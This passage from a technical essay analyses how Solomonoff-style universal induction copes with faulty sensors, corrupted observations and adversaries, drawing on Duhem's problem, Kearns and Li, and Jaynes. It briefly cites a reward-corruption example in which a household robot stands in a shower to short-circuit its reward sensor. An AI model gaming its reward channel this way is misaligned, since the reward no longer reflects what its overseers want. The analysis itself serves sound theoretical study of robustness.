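where the first factor is the prior odds and the second compares the probabilities that they gave to the record. If P and Q give the same probability to every possible record, the second factor is always 1 and the odds never move. Say that each inversion takes ten bits of code, so that Q is 20 bits longer than P. The odds start at about a million to one in favour of the honest sensor, and after a billion readings they are still a million to one. The eclipse theory started with the same handicap and made it up in about three eclipses.

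Most people would also think the sensor is probably accurate, but the predictor's confidence in this comes entirely from its prior. If somebody did wire the sensor backwards, the predictor would keep million-to-one odds against the truth forever, without any increase in its log loss.

The choice of universal machine also matters more here than elsewhere. Sterkenburg points out that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights of the mixture. Enough data can outweigh that choice when two programs predict differently, but not when they predict the same things, so a machine with a different set of basic instructions could put Q permanently ahead of P.

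(In the other form of M, the mixture over probability distributions, P and Q don't even appear separately. They define the same distribution over records, so they share one entry and one weight.)

### Which part of a program is the sensor?

Even a single program can leave open whether the sensor is faulty or the world is surprising. For example, a program might add two numbers at each step and print the sum. The first number rises and falls with the seasons, and the second rises by a hundredth of a degree a month. The sum matches a long temperature record perfectly, and no other program comes close.

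A program that outputs a thermometer's rising readings contains a number that increases, but nothing labels that number as part of the world (a warming climate) or part of the sensor (an ageing thermometer). A human programmer might name the variable "climate" or "drift", but the name makes no difference to what the code does. The shortest program may not even have separate parts for the world and the sensor. In the light sensor example, the two inversions cancel, so a compact program for the sensor's record leaves both out.

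Scientific realists, who hold that a good theory describes things that exist whether or not anyone observes them, object that the programs in universal induction don't refer to anything. The equation a = bc can express Newton's second law or the power in an electric circuit, and students need teachers and laboratory work to learn which one is meant. Machine code is even harder to interpret, since one would first have to recover the equations from it. On this view, giving a program a high weight doesn't yet amount to believing that the thermometer is broken.

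Instrumentalists reply that theories are tools for prediction and need to do nothing more. Rathmanner and Hutter take roughly this position, arguing that people often overturn their models and that good decisions depend on the predictions. Suppose a gardener wonders whether her greenhouse is too cold. If her record also includes how the leaves look each morning, much of her question becomes whether the record will show brown leaves, which the convergence theorem covers.

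The reply works for anything that will reach the record by some other route. It doesn't help a gardener who is growing plants for someone else in a greenhouse she will never visit, with a thermometer as her only instrument. She wants to know how the plants are doing, but the predictor can only predict the thermometer's readings.

"All ravens are black" can be a claim about birds or about the record of observations, and the two are different. In a simple model where each observation is an independent random draw from the population, Rathmanner and Hutter report that both claims become practically certain if they are true. For Solomonoff's M, which covers a much wider range of hypotheses, they state the result for the claim about the record. The simple model supports the claim about birds because it assumes that the observer records each bird correctly.

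### Theory or auxiliary assumption?

Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this problem for a century. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, noticed that a theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing is disturbing them. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (Duhem, quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

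Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian answer in 1979, using an episode from astronomy. The moon's motion was slowly speeding up. Laplace had calculated that Newtonian theory accounted for this, but John Couch Adams found an oversight in the mathematics, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

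Dorling asked whether a rational person with plausible starting beliefs would have done the same. He gave the theory T a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption A 0.6, and treated them as independent. T and A together rule out the observed result. If A is false, an unknown influence is at work, and the result has a probability of about 1/20 whether or not T is true. If A is true and T is false, some rival theory must explain the result. Few could, so the result has a probability of only 1/1,000.

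| | Prior | Probability of the result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.100 |

The theory drops from 0.9 to 0.897. The auxiliary assumption drops from 0.6 to 0.003.

A takes the blame mainly because the result had a probability of only 1/1,000 if T was false and A was true, not because A was less probable than T to begin with. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows this by swapping the priors. With T at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, and A still falls to 0.067. The serious rivals to Newton's theory predicted the moon's motion no better than his did, so abandoning his theory would not have helped. If the rivals had all predicted the result as well as an unknown influence did,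 the 1/1,000 would have been 1/20. With the swapped priors, T would then fall to 0.13 and A only to 0.78.

The same reasoning applies to sensors, where T is the theory about the world and A is the assumption that the sensor is working. An odd reading counts against the theory if some reasonable alternative world would make it unsurprising, and against the sensor otherwise.

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls this kind of exercise a homework problem, in which one is given a verdict and looks for probabilities that lead to it. If T and A exchange roles in all the numbers, the same arithmetic leads to blaming Newton's theory instead. She also doubts the 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for every other theory of gravity, including those nobody had thought of. She thinks the anomaly by itself showed at most that astronomers had no good grounds for ruling out an error in A, whereas a posterior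 of 0.003 amounts to saying A is refuted. In her view, a scientist who wants to blame tidal friction should find evidence of it.

Universal induction answers part of the objection. It fixes its weights by a general rule before any data come in, so nobody can adjust them to suit a particular episode, though they still depend on which universal machine somebody chooses. It also has no special category for theories that nobody has thought of, because the mixture already includes every computable one. But Mayo's practical advice still applies. If the programs that model a faulty sensor and the programs that model a surprising world make the same predictions for everything in the record, only a new kind of observation, one for which their predictions differ, can shift the odds between them.

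### Three thermometers

Such observations usually come from a second instrument. Suppose a water tank has three thermometers, A, B and C. All three read 20 degrees until A jumps to 35 and stays there.

Suppose the water temperature really jumps about once in 1,000 readings, so a jump takes 10 bits to encode. Each thermometer fails about once in a million readings, independently of the others, so a failure takes 20 bits. Specifying the new value takes another 7 bits in either case. The thermometers also share a power supply, which fails about once in 16 million readings (24 bits) and then shifts all three readings by the same amount.

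| What the record contains | Explanation | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only A exists, and it jumps | The water warmed | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| | A failed | 20 + 7 = 27 |
| A jumps, B and C stay at 20 | A failed | 20 + 7 = 27 |
| | The water warmed, and B and C failed | 17 + 20 + 20 = 57 |
| All three jump to 35 | The water warmed | 17 |
| | Three separate failures | 3 × 27 = 81 |
| | The power supply failed | 24 + 7 = 31 |

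With one thermometer, the predictor favours a real change in the water by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one. With three, the same jump in A favours a faulty thermometer by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. The margin would be even larger if the table added bits to the real-change explanation for the coincidence that B and C both froze at exactly their old reading.

Redundancy also explains why the leading programs would contain anything like a temperature. Suppose that on a normal day the water moves each minute by one of four equally likely steps, which takes two bits to record. A program that treats the three thermometers as unrelated needs six bits a minute, while one that computes a single number and copies it to all three needs two. If the second program is 200 bits longer, it makes up the difference in 50 minutes. It now contains a quantity that all three readings depend on, and any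 fault appears as something that affects only one reading. This gives the realist a partial answer, because a reader has a principled reason to call the shared quantity "temperature" even though nothing in the code carries that label.

That reason is weaker if the instruments can fail together, however. When all three thermometers jump at once, the record almost completely rules out separate failures, which take 81 bits to describe, against 17 for warm water. It does much less to rule out a failure of their shared power supply, which takes only 14 bits more than warm water. Those 14 bits come entirely from the assumed rates of the two events. Adding seven more thermometers on the same supply would raise the figure for separate failures to 270 bits but wouldn't change the comparison between warm water and a bad supply. If the supply were less reliable and failed once in 256 readings, its failure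 would take 15 bits, and the predictor would favour it over warm water by four to one, whether there were three thermometers or 300. Engineers call a shared failure like this a *common-cause fault*. More readings of the same kind can't show whether the common cause is the temperature of the water or the voltage of the supply.

A different kind of instrument can distinguish a bad power supply from warm water. A mercury thermometer, for example, needs no electricity. If one with the same one-in-a-million failure rate is in the tank and stays at 20 while the other three jump, a bad supply takes 31 bits to describe, and warm water with a failed mercury thermometer takes 37. This one independent instrument changes the odds from 16,000 to one for warm water to 64 to one against it.

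### A prior over worlds and channels

One can give universal induction the separate variable it lacks for the true state of the world by putting weights on pairs of a world W and a channel C instead of on whole programs. Each pair gets the weight 2^(−K(W)−K(C)) and gives the record the probability μ(x) defined by the sum at the start of this section. Bayes' rule then updates the weights of the pairs and, within each pair, gives the probability of each hidden state given the record. Averaging these probabilities over the pairs answers the question "how probable is it that the water is really above 30 degrees?", which ordinary universal induction cannot express.

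This repair makes almost no difference to prediction. The new mixture includes every hypothesis in the original as a world with a perfect channel, so it dominates M. M also dominates the new mixture, provided that the worlds and channels come from the same broad class of hypotheses as M's. The total log losses of the two predictors therefore differ by at most a constant on any record. The pairs add only an answer about the hidden state, and this answer is no more reliable than the assumptions used to reach it.

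Those assumptions have to be strong. A 1,000-bit world with a 10-bit perfect channel has the same total length as a 10-bit world in which nothing ever happens, with a 1,000-bit channel that generates all the readings. The two pairs start with equal weight because each takes 1,010 bits, and their weights stay equal because both give the same probability to every record. Without further restrictions, a predictor using the pair prior can't even rule out that the whole world is an artefact of the sensor.

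One restriction is to penalise complexity in the channel more heavily, for instance by counting its bits twice. The pair with the perfect channel then takes 1,020 bits and the pair with the empty world 2,010, so the perfect channel is preferred. But the same rule would also favour a strange world over a complicated fault when the fault was real. Another restriction is to limit what a channel can do, for example by letting it corrupt at most one reading in a hundred, or by declaring one instrument trustworthy. A third is to require the hidden states to obey laws established by other means. An engineer could sensibly assume any of these about a particular sensor, but none follows from simplicity alone. Nor can they be fully tested from any record, because a channel that breaks the rule can always produce the same record as one that keeps it in a different world. Splitting hypotheses into worlds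 and channels also assumes a clean line between the two, but real sensors are physical objects and so part of the world.

### Limits that bind every learner

Perhaps a cleverer method would do without such assumptions. Results from learning theory show that none can, even with unlimited data and computing power.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that has to work out a rule for sorting things into two classes from examples of each. With probability β, an adversary replaces an example with anything it likes. The learner must find a rule whose error rate is below ε on both classes, whatever the distribution of the honest examples. Kearns and Li proved that, for all but trivial sets of possible rules, no learner can do this unless

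β < ε / (1 + ε).

For an error rate below 10%, then, the adversary must control fewer than one example in eleven.

In the proof, an adversary makes two different rules produce the same data. Suppose someone is learning which mushrooms are edible. Brown ones are edible under both rules, red ones only under the first and white ones only under the second. If the first rule is true, uncorrupted examples of edible mushrooms are 90% brown and 10% red. The adversary replaces one in eleven with a white one, and the learner sees 9/11 brown, 1/11 red and 1/11 white. If the second rule is true, uncorrupted examples are 90% brown and 10% white, the adversary inserts red ones, and the learner sees the same proportions. The adversary can corrupt the examples of poisonous mushrooms in the same way. Whatever the learner concludes about the red and white mushrooms, under one of the rules it will be wrong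 about at least 10% of either the edible or the poisonous mushrooms.

Universal induction would have no trouble predicting this stream. It would soon expect red and white mushrooms one time in eleven each, which is how often they appear. But Kearns and Li want the learner to find the rule behind the honest examples, and they say explicitly that it need not fit the noise. The corrupted stream doesn't contain enough information to identify that rule. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) similarly notes that in several adversarial models, the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error of any learning algorithm.

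Random errors are much less harmful. If a teacher mislabels examples at random, many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy, as long as the error rate stays some fixed distance below one half. This condition is needed because a teacher who mislabels 30% of examples under one rule produces the same data as a teacher who mislabels 70% under the opposite rule. Assuming a rate below one half therefore means assuming that the sensor doesn't usually invert its readings.

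*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses an inversion to prove an impossibility result for agents that learn from rewards. Each state of the environment has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The agent knows only which pairs of true reward and corruption are possible. In the paper's example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

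If every pair of true reward and corruption is possible, each has a mirror image in which the true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption undoes the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way. Over 100 steps, an agent that earns 80 in one earns 20 in the other. If the best possible behaviour would earn 100 in either case, the agent falls short by 20 in the first and by 80 in the second, and no agent can guarantee a shortfall of less than 50. Everitt and colleagues show that, in general, no agent's worst-case shortfall is less than half that of the worst agent. Even if the robot suspects the shower and bakes cakes instead, the cake reward may be the corrupt one.

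Limiting the amount of corruption doesn't fix this by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states are corrupt and the agent can move freely, yet a Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. With ten states at risk, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. This happens because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reading from a corrupt state.

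Checking each state from elsewhere does help. Suppose the agent can observe a state's reward from several vantage points, at most q of which are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a vantage point known to be safe or from more than 2q vantage points. In the second case it takes a majority vote, which works because at most q observations can be wrong and all the others must agree.

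When q = 1, the vote needs more than two instruments, so the tank's three thermometers are enough. The theorem gives certainty, rather than the earlier odds of a billion to one, because it assumes that two instruments never fail together. A shared power supply breaks that assumption. If one fault can corrupt three instruments at once, q is at least 3 and the vote needs at least seven instruments, with at least four on a different supply. The agent can't learn q from its observations, because corruption that is consistent across every vantage point looks the same as no corruption. Someone who knows how the instruments are wired has to specify q.

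## What can an adversary who chooses some of the observations do?

Independent instruments help someone find out what is true, but an adversary may only want to make the predictor's forecasts of its own record as bad as possible. The adversary's success depends on how many bits they control and what they can compute.

### A limited number of flips

Suppose an adversary knows exactly how the predictor works and flips k bits of their choice in an n-bit record.

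Take any hypothesis ν that does well on the clean record and build a new one from it: "produce a record as ν does, then flip k of the first n bits, with every choice of positions equally likely". There are C(n,k) choices, and one of them is the adversary's. The new hypothesis therefore gives the corrupted record at least 1/C(n,k) of the probability that ν gives the clean one. Since the mixture contains the new hypothesis too, the loss bound gives, up to a constant,

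M's loss on the corrupted record ≤ ν's loss on the clean record + K(ν) + log C(n,k) + K(n,k),

where K(n,k) is the number of bits it takes to specify n and k.

For ten flips in a million bits, log C(n,k) is about 178. The new hypothesis gives every set of ten positions equal weight, so no choice of positions adds more than about 178 bits, even if the adversary doesn't choose at random. Some choices add much less. For example, flipping every 100,000th bit follows a short rule, and the mixture contains a hypothesis that includes that rule.

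If a 1,000-bit program prints the clean record, someone who always guesses the likelier bit makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses. If an adversary flips ten bits, that limit rises to about 1,178. Ten flips can cause more than ten mistakes because each flip shifts weight towards programs that happened to predict it, which may cause further wrong guesses for a while.

If the adversary can flip a fixed share of the bits, the penalty grows with the length of the record, at the rate derived earlier for a faulty sensor. The bound also doesn't restrict when the losses occur, so an adversary with a single flip can save it for the one reading that somebody is about to act on.

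### An adversary who follows a program

Now suppose the adversary can change any bit at any time, but a program makes their choices. The program may read the whole record so far and toss coins. The adversary is then a computable observation channel, so the convergence theorem applies, and in the long run the predictor forecasts the tampering as well as it forecasts anything else.

An adversary of this kind can't look up M's forecasts, because no program computes them. Sterkenburg proves that no program can even confirm, whenever it is true, that M gives the next 1 a probability above one half. If one could, the adversary could record 1s until the confirmation came, record a single 0, and then start again. The confirmation would always come, because an endless run of 1s is a computable continuation and M converges on it. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s to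 which M had given a probability below one half. This is impossible, because M converges on every computable sequence.

Real predictors lack this protection because they are computable. An adversary with a copy of the code can run it before each observation and produce the kind of sequence Putnam described, which defeats the predictor for ever. Ideal universal induction would learn that sequence, because a program can generate it by running the predictor's code and outputting the opposite of each prediction. For physical machines, much depends on whether the adversary has enough computing power to run the predictor's code.

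### An adversary who reads the forecasts

The worst case is an adversary who somehow receives the ideal predictor's forecast before each observation and always records the bit that the forecast gave the lower probability. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) study a sequence of this kind in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*.

With normalised M, the less expected bit has probability at most one half. An adversary who always chooses that bit therefore makes the predictor lose at least one bit at every step, or at least n bits in n steps.

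But no computable rival does much better. The adversary has kept the probability of the record x at or below 2^(−n), and dominance says that this probability is at least 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) for every hypothesis ν. Putting the two together,

ν(x) ≤ 2^(K(ν)−n), so ν's loss ≥ n − K(ν).

A rival predictor that takes 1,000 bits to describe can therefore get at most about 1,000 bits ahead over the whole infinite sequence. After a million steps, it has itself lost at least about 999,000 bits.

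The fair-coin hypothesis loses exactly one bit per step, so M loses at most n bits plus a constant over n steps. Since M also loses at least one bit at each step, its losses above one bit per step add up to no more than that constant, and its forecasts therefore approach 50–50. The adversary can thus make M predict no better than a coin toss, but only by recording a sequence with no pattern that any program could exploit. An adversary who wants the record to look like the output of a working thermometer can't do this.

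### Sequences that look random

Surprisingly, the adversary's sequence is random by the standard definition. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* relative to a source μ if the probability M gives to each beginning of the sequence is at most some fixed multiple of the probability μ gives it. Such a sequence passes every test for randomness that a program could apply, including tests of its long-run frequencies. μ produces such a sequence with probability one.

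Solomonoff proved that M's forecasts converge to the source's with probability one, but Hutter and Muchnik proved that, for at least some versions of M, they fail to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence α, which an adversary could choose. Since a computer can approximate M from below, it can also produce a series of provisional versions of α, and in the variant that Hutter and Muchnik use, these only move later in dictionary order. A program can therefore confirm that a string comes before α, but never that one comes after it.

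This one-sided knowledge is enough to build a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences that come before α. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the hypothesis gives the 0 a probability of 1, because a 1 in that place would lead to sequences beyond α. A mixture of eight parts of this hypothesis and one part of M still dominates everything that M dominates, so it is an equally good universal prior. But it gives those 0s a probability of at least 2/3, while the correct probability for a fair coin is 1/2. The share of positions with such 0s doesn't shrink to zero, so the forecasts never converge to 1/2.

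This adds little log loss. The new prior's lower loss on those 0s is offset by higher loss elsewhere. Its total loss on α stays within a constant of n, so the loss bound holds even though convergence fails.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) later proved, in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended both results from fair coins to any computable source whose probability for the next bit always stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Many models of a noisy sensor fit that description. Saarinen's extension of the 2013 result relies on the fact that M's probabilities for 0 and 1 keep adding up to less than one, so the argument doesn't carry over to normalised M, whose probabilities always add up to one.

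Saarinen calls these sequences adversarial because they look as if someone had built them to fool M. The term seems right, since the source itself has zero probability of producing one. Hutter and Muchnik also show that chance rarely causes even moderate damage. For a 1,000-bit source, a standard measure of total forecasting error has an expected value of at most about 693, and the probability that it exceeds this by 20 or more is under one in 22,000.

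They also found a repair, a different mixture that leaves out most hypotheses that leak probability. Its forecasts converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence from any computable source. However, it does not dominate everything that M does, and the bound they prove on its errors is doubly exponential in the complexity of the source.

### When only some of the bits follow a rule

An adversary who controls every bit is rare. More often some observations are sound and others could be anything. The simplest example is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, as in

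11 00 00 11 00 11 11 …

while an adversary chooses the odd bits. Here the even bits are the *selected bits*, meaning the positions that follow a computable rule while the rest are arbitrary. The arbitrary bits need not come from an enemy. They could be photographs of handwritten letters, with the selected bits giving the correct label for each, or they could be an agent's own actions.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) write in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that "any child will quickly learn the pattern" when each even bit copies the odd bit before it. Yet neither of the main guarantees shows that universal induction will learn it. The convergence theorem requires the whole sequence to come from a computable source, and the odd bits may not. The loss bound does apply. The hypothesis that the odd bits are coin tosses and the even bits are copies loses one bit per pair, so M's total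 loss is at most one bit per pair plus a constant. But this bound limits only the combined loss on odd and even bits. If M did better than a coin on the odd bits, it could lose the difference on the even bits without breaking the bound.

Hutter had raised the question some years earlier, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed it as unsolved. The answer depends on normalisation, which had hardly mattered in earlier results. M itself can fail to learn the copying rule, while normalised M learns every rule of this kind.

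#### How M fails

The failure comes from programs that stop printing. For each number n, Lattimore and colleagues construct a string z after which M gives almost no probability to any further bit. They start with the empty string and run the approximation to M. Whenever it shows that one of the two one-bit extensions of z has weight above 2^(−n), they add the other bit to z. Each addition discards more than 2^(−n) of a total weight of at most one, so the process ends. After that, neither extension of z has weight above 2^(−n).

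The string z itself has a much larger weight, at least about 2^(−K(n)), because a program that contains the number n can follow the same procedure, print z and then go silent. The probability that anything follows z is therefore at most about

2^(1−n) / 2^(−K(n)) = 2^(1−n+K(n)).

For n = 100, K(n) is at most about 13 bits plus a constant, so this is roughly 2^(−86), ignoring the constant.

Joining such strings, with n growing fast enough, gives an infinite sequence in which M repeatedly assigns nearly all its probability to the record ending. The construction then writes every bit twice. A few extra instructions turn a program that stops producing output after some z into one that stops halfway through a pair. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore assigns at least a fixed positive probability to the record stopping there, so its probability for the correct bit can't converge to 1.

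The missing probability doesn't go to the wrong bit. M's probability for the correct bit always stays above some positive number, and someone who guessed the likelier bit would eventually be right every time. The result also depends somewhat on the definition of M. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who allow a wider choice of universal priors, think the failure occurs for some of them but not all.

#### Why normalised M succeeds

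Let f be a computable rule that, given the bits so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. Suppose that f makes infinitely many predictions and that all of them are correct. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the probability normalised M assigns to the predicted bits then converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

The proof concerns the programs that print the true record so far and then the wrong bit. Because f is computable, a machine can monitor every program's output and cut it off when it first breaks the rule. The output of each program that prints the wrong bit then has a definite last bit, so the program behaves like one that prints a single finite string and halts.

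Write m(x) for the combined weight of the programs that print exactly x and halt, which is about 2^(−K(x)). After the cut, the weight that M gives to the record with the wrong bit added is at most a constant times m of that string. Changing the last bit of a string alters its description length by at most a constant, so the same limit holds, with a different constant, for m of the record with the *right* bit added. If x is the record including the right bit, then

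probability of the wrong bit ≤ constant × m(x) / M(x).

The numerator counts only the programs that print x and then stop, while the denominator counts all programs that print x, whether or not they continue. The proof needs this ratio to tend to zero as the record grows. Lattimore and colleagues took that fact from a 2010 private communication by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version, but their own work now supplies a proof. They show that the ratios along any sequence, each raised to a power greater than one, have a finite sum, so the ratios must tend to zero.

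The rule only has to give an answer at each stage of the actual record, not for every possible record. Suppose, for example, that the adversary writes into the record a program that prints at least one bit, the next observation is the first bit it prints, and the pattern repeats with a new program. Normalised M learns to predict these output bits whichever programs the adversary chooses. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules that signal an abstention only by running for ever, because then a machine can't always detect when a program first breaks the rule.

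### How fast it learns the rule

When a k-bit program prints the entire sequence, the probabilities that M gives to wrong bits add up to at most about 0.69k. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds when a rule determines only selected bits, with the length of the rule in place of k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that it doesn't. Even for the copying rule, an adversary can choose the odd bits so that the probabilities M gives to wrong even bits add up to infinity.

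However, the sum grows very slowly. At infinitely many lengths N, the errors so far add up to at least a constant times log N / log log N. Without the constant, this bound is 4.6 for a million bits and 7.5 for a trillion. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove an upper limit, which for a fixed rule grows roughly as the square of log N.

The sum of the errors is always finite if each error is first raised to a power greater than one. For example, if the squared errors add up to at most S, the wrong bit has a probability of 10% or more at no more than 100·S of the selected positions, and the likelier bit is wrong at no more than 4·S of them. So normalised M makes only finitely many wrong guesses about the selected bits, even against an adversary who reads its forecasts.

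The number could still be enormous, because the limit Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove is exponential in the length of the rule. They prove a much lower limit for *online classification*, where the inputs are arbitrary but a fixed rule computes each label from its input. The table gives the limits on the summed squared errors, omitting unknown constant factors that differ between the columns.

| Length of the program or rule | Program prints the whole sequence | Classification rule | Any computable rule for selected bits |
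|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 122,000 | 10 billion |
| 20 bits | 14 | 2.8 million | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| 50 bits | 35 | 127 million | 7.9 × 10^36 |

The bounds in the classification column are polynomial in the length of the rule. They hold only if the rule finishes within some computable time limit fixed in advance, and the choice of limit affects the hidden constants.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. A short program could do this, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complicated. Solomonoff's convergence bound includes the length of that distribution's description, whereas Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound depends only on the classifier and holds for any series of films, including one an adversary picked.

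Classification is easier because every candidate rule makes a prediction after each input, so the learner can follow the majority. If there are 2^k candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of those left, so the learner makes at most k mistakes. The proof of the polynomial limit builds on this old idea. In the general case of rules for selected bits, one candidate may predict a bit that another doesn't, so a simple majority vote no longer works. Nobody knows whether a polynomial limit also holds in the general case.

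#### Why the errors can add up to infinity

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove the slow divergence with a game. Alice places weights on strings, up to a total of one. A weight on a string represents programs that obey the rule up to that point and then break it. Bob distributes a probability of one over the branching tree of strings, so his probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to at most one, his probabilities for 00 and 01 add up to at most his probability for 0, and so on. Alice's weight divided by Bob's probability represents the error at each point. Alice wants the sum of these ratios to be large along some sequence, and Bob wants it to stay small along every sequence. Both players can only raise the values they have assigned, just as an approximation to M from below can only rise.

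Suppose Bob tries to keep the sum at or below 1. Alice first places 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on the string 00. Bob must now give 0 a probability of at least 1/2. If he gives it more than 1/2, he has less than 1/2 left for the string 1, so Alice places her remaining 1/2 there and gets a ratio above 1. If he gives it exactly 1/2, he has to pass all of that on to 00. Alice then places her remaining 1/2 on 01. Bob can raise the probability of 0 to at most 1 and that of 01 to at most 1/2, so the sum is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

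If Bob had known Alice's moves in advance, he could have kept the sum at 1. He loses because he has to commit before he sees where she will put the rest. Alice can make the sum as large as she likes by nesting traps like this on longer and longer strings.

### Fearful sequences

The divergence has an odd consequence for the old puzzle of how probable it is that the sun will always rise, given that it has risen every day so far. If each sunrise is a 0, then after a long enough run of 0s, M's probability that the run will continue forever is close to 1.

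Suppose now that an arbitrary bit comes before each sunrise, so that only the even bits have to be 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some choices of the arbitrary bits, the product of the probabilities that M gives to each day's sunrise is zero. The forecast for tomorrow becomes ever more certain, yet the probability of an eventual failure is 1. They call such sequences *fearful*. They imagine a person with a black box that produces extra information every day. This person might come to expect that the sun will fail to rise some day, without ever worrying about tomorrow.

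A simple series shows how both can be true. Suppose that the predicted chance of failure on day n is 1/n. By day 1,000 it is only 0.1%. But the chance of getting from day 1,001 to day 2,000 without a failure is

(1000/1001) × (1001/1002) × … × (1999/2000) = 1000/2000,

or one half. The chance of getting from day 2,001 to day 4,000 is also one half, and so on without end, so the chance of never having a failure is zero.

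No computable process has any chance of producing a fearful sequence, even if it involves randomness. This follows from dominance. Suppose that a computable source P always obeys the rule, so that it gives every sunrise a probability of 1 and loses nothing on the even bits. M's expected extra loss relative to P, over all the bits together, is at most about K(P) bits. With normalised M, no position makes a negative contribution to this total on average, so the even bits alone account for at most K(P) bits of expected loss. On a fearful sequence, M's loss on the even bits would be infinite. A loss with a finite average is infinite with probability zero. (If P sometimes breaks the rule, the same argument works for the part of its probability that lies on sequences that obey it.)

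An adversary therefore can't create a fearful sequence by running a program, tossing coins or combining the two. One version of the universal prior takes the arbitrary bits as given instead of predicting them, and its errors on a classifier's labels have a finite sum.

### When the adversary hides which bits are clean

The theorems about selected bits require that the rule can determine from the record so far whether it predicts the next bit, and that its predictions are always correct. In the copying example, the clean bits are those in even positions.

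A finite number of exceptions does no harm in the limit. If the adversary corrupts ten of the even bits and then stops, a longer rule abstains at those ten positions and is right everywhere else, so normalised M still learns to copy. Listing ten positions among a million adds only 178 bits to the bound on total loss, but it multiplies the proven exponential bound on errors for selected bits by an enormous factor.

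Suppose instead that the adversary may spoil any one even-numbered bit in each successive hundred, forever, and chooses which one at the last moment. A rule that always copies will be wrong infinitely often. A rule that abstained whenever the adversary was about to interfere would never be wrong, but it may be impossible to compute when to abstain. The theorems don't cover an adversary who hides in this way which observations are clean. None of them states this limit, but it follows from their conditions.

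The loss bound still applies. A hypothesis that treats the odd bits as coin tosses and the even bits as copies that are correct 99% of the time loses about 1.08 bits per pair, so M's average loss can't stay above that. But the bound again limits the combined loss on both bits, so it doesn't guarantee that the forecasts for the even bits will settle near 99%. Such a guarantee would require a theorem for rules that hold only with a certain probability, which Lattimore and colleagues left as an open question.

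The designer of a record can sometimes ensure in advance that these conditions hold. Suppose every tenth entry comes from a tamper-proof instrument, and some computable rule determines each of these entries from everything recorded before it. Normalised M will then learn to predict these entries, even if an adversary writes all the others.

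## Could it conclude that someone is feeding it its observations?

A predictor can fail to detect tampering with its observations, and it can also infer tampering where there is none. The universal mixture allows both mistakes because a program can express the hypothesis "somebody is staging all of this". Deciding how much weight to give that hypothesis is an old problem about testimony, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a famous case.

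### The telepathy experiments

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes discusses a published report about Gloria Stewart, who guessed cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 guesses, luck would give about 7,420 successes, plus or minus 77, but the report gave 9,410. This result favors the hypothesis that telepathy made her right 25.36% of the time over luck by about 450 bits. Jaynes put his own prior for telepathy at one in ten billion, which counts against it by only 33 bits.

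Jaynes still didn't believe she was telepathic. He had only a report of the guesses, and several ordinary hypotheses predict that report just as well as telepathy does. The experimenters might have miscounted, left out her bad days or made everything up, or she might have used a small mirror. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

As a smaller example, suppose a friend says that a dinner guest correctly named several cards in a row, each with a one-in-five chance of being guessed. Suppose also that the prior probability is one in 1,000 for a trick and one in ten billion for telepathy, and that either would produce a perfect score.

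| Cards named correctly | Luck | Trick | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 | 24% | 76% | 1 in 13 million |
| 10 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 | 1 in 95 billion | almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |

More cards rule out luck, but they can't push telepathy above one in ten million, because a trick explains every extra card equally well.

Jaynes goes further and says that such reports have the opposite of their intended effect. In the table, however, telepathy ends up 1,000 times more probable than it began. A reader of *Converging and diverging views* (2009), a blog post that reproduces the next part of the chapter, objected similarly that even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true. That is often so, but a perfect score can make telepathy less probable. If a real telepath would name ten cards in a row correctly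 only once in 10,000 attempts, while a trickster always would, a perfect score lowers the probability of telepathy tenfold, to one in 100 billion.

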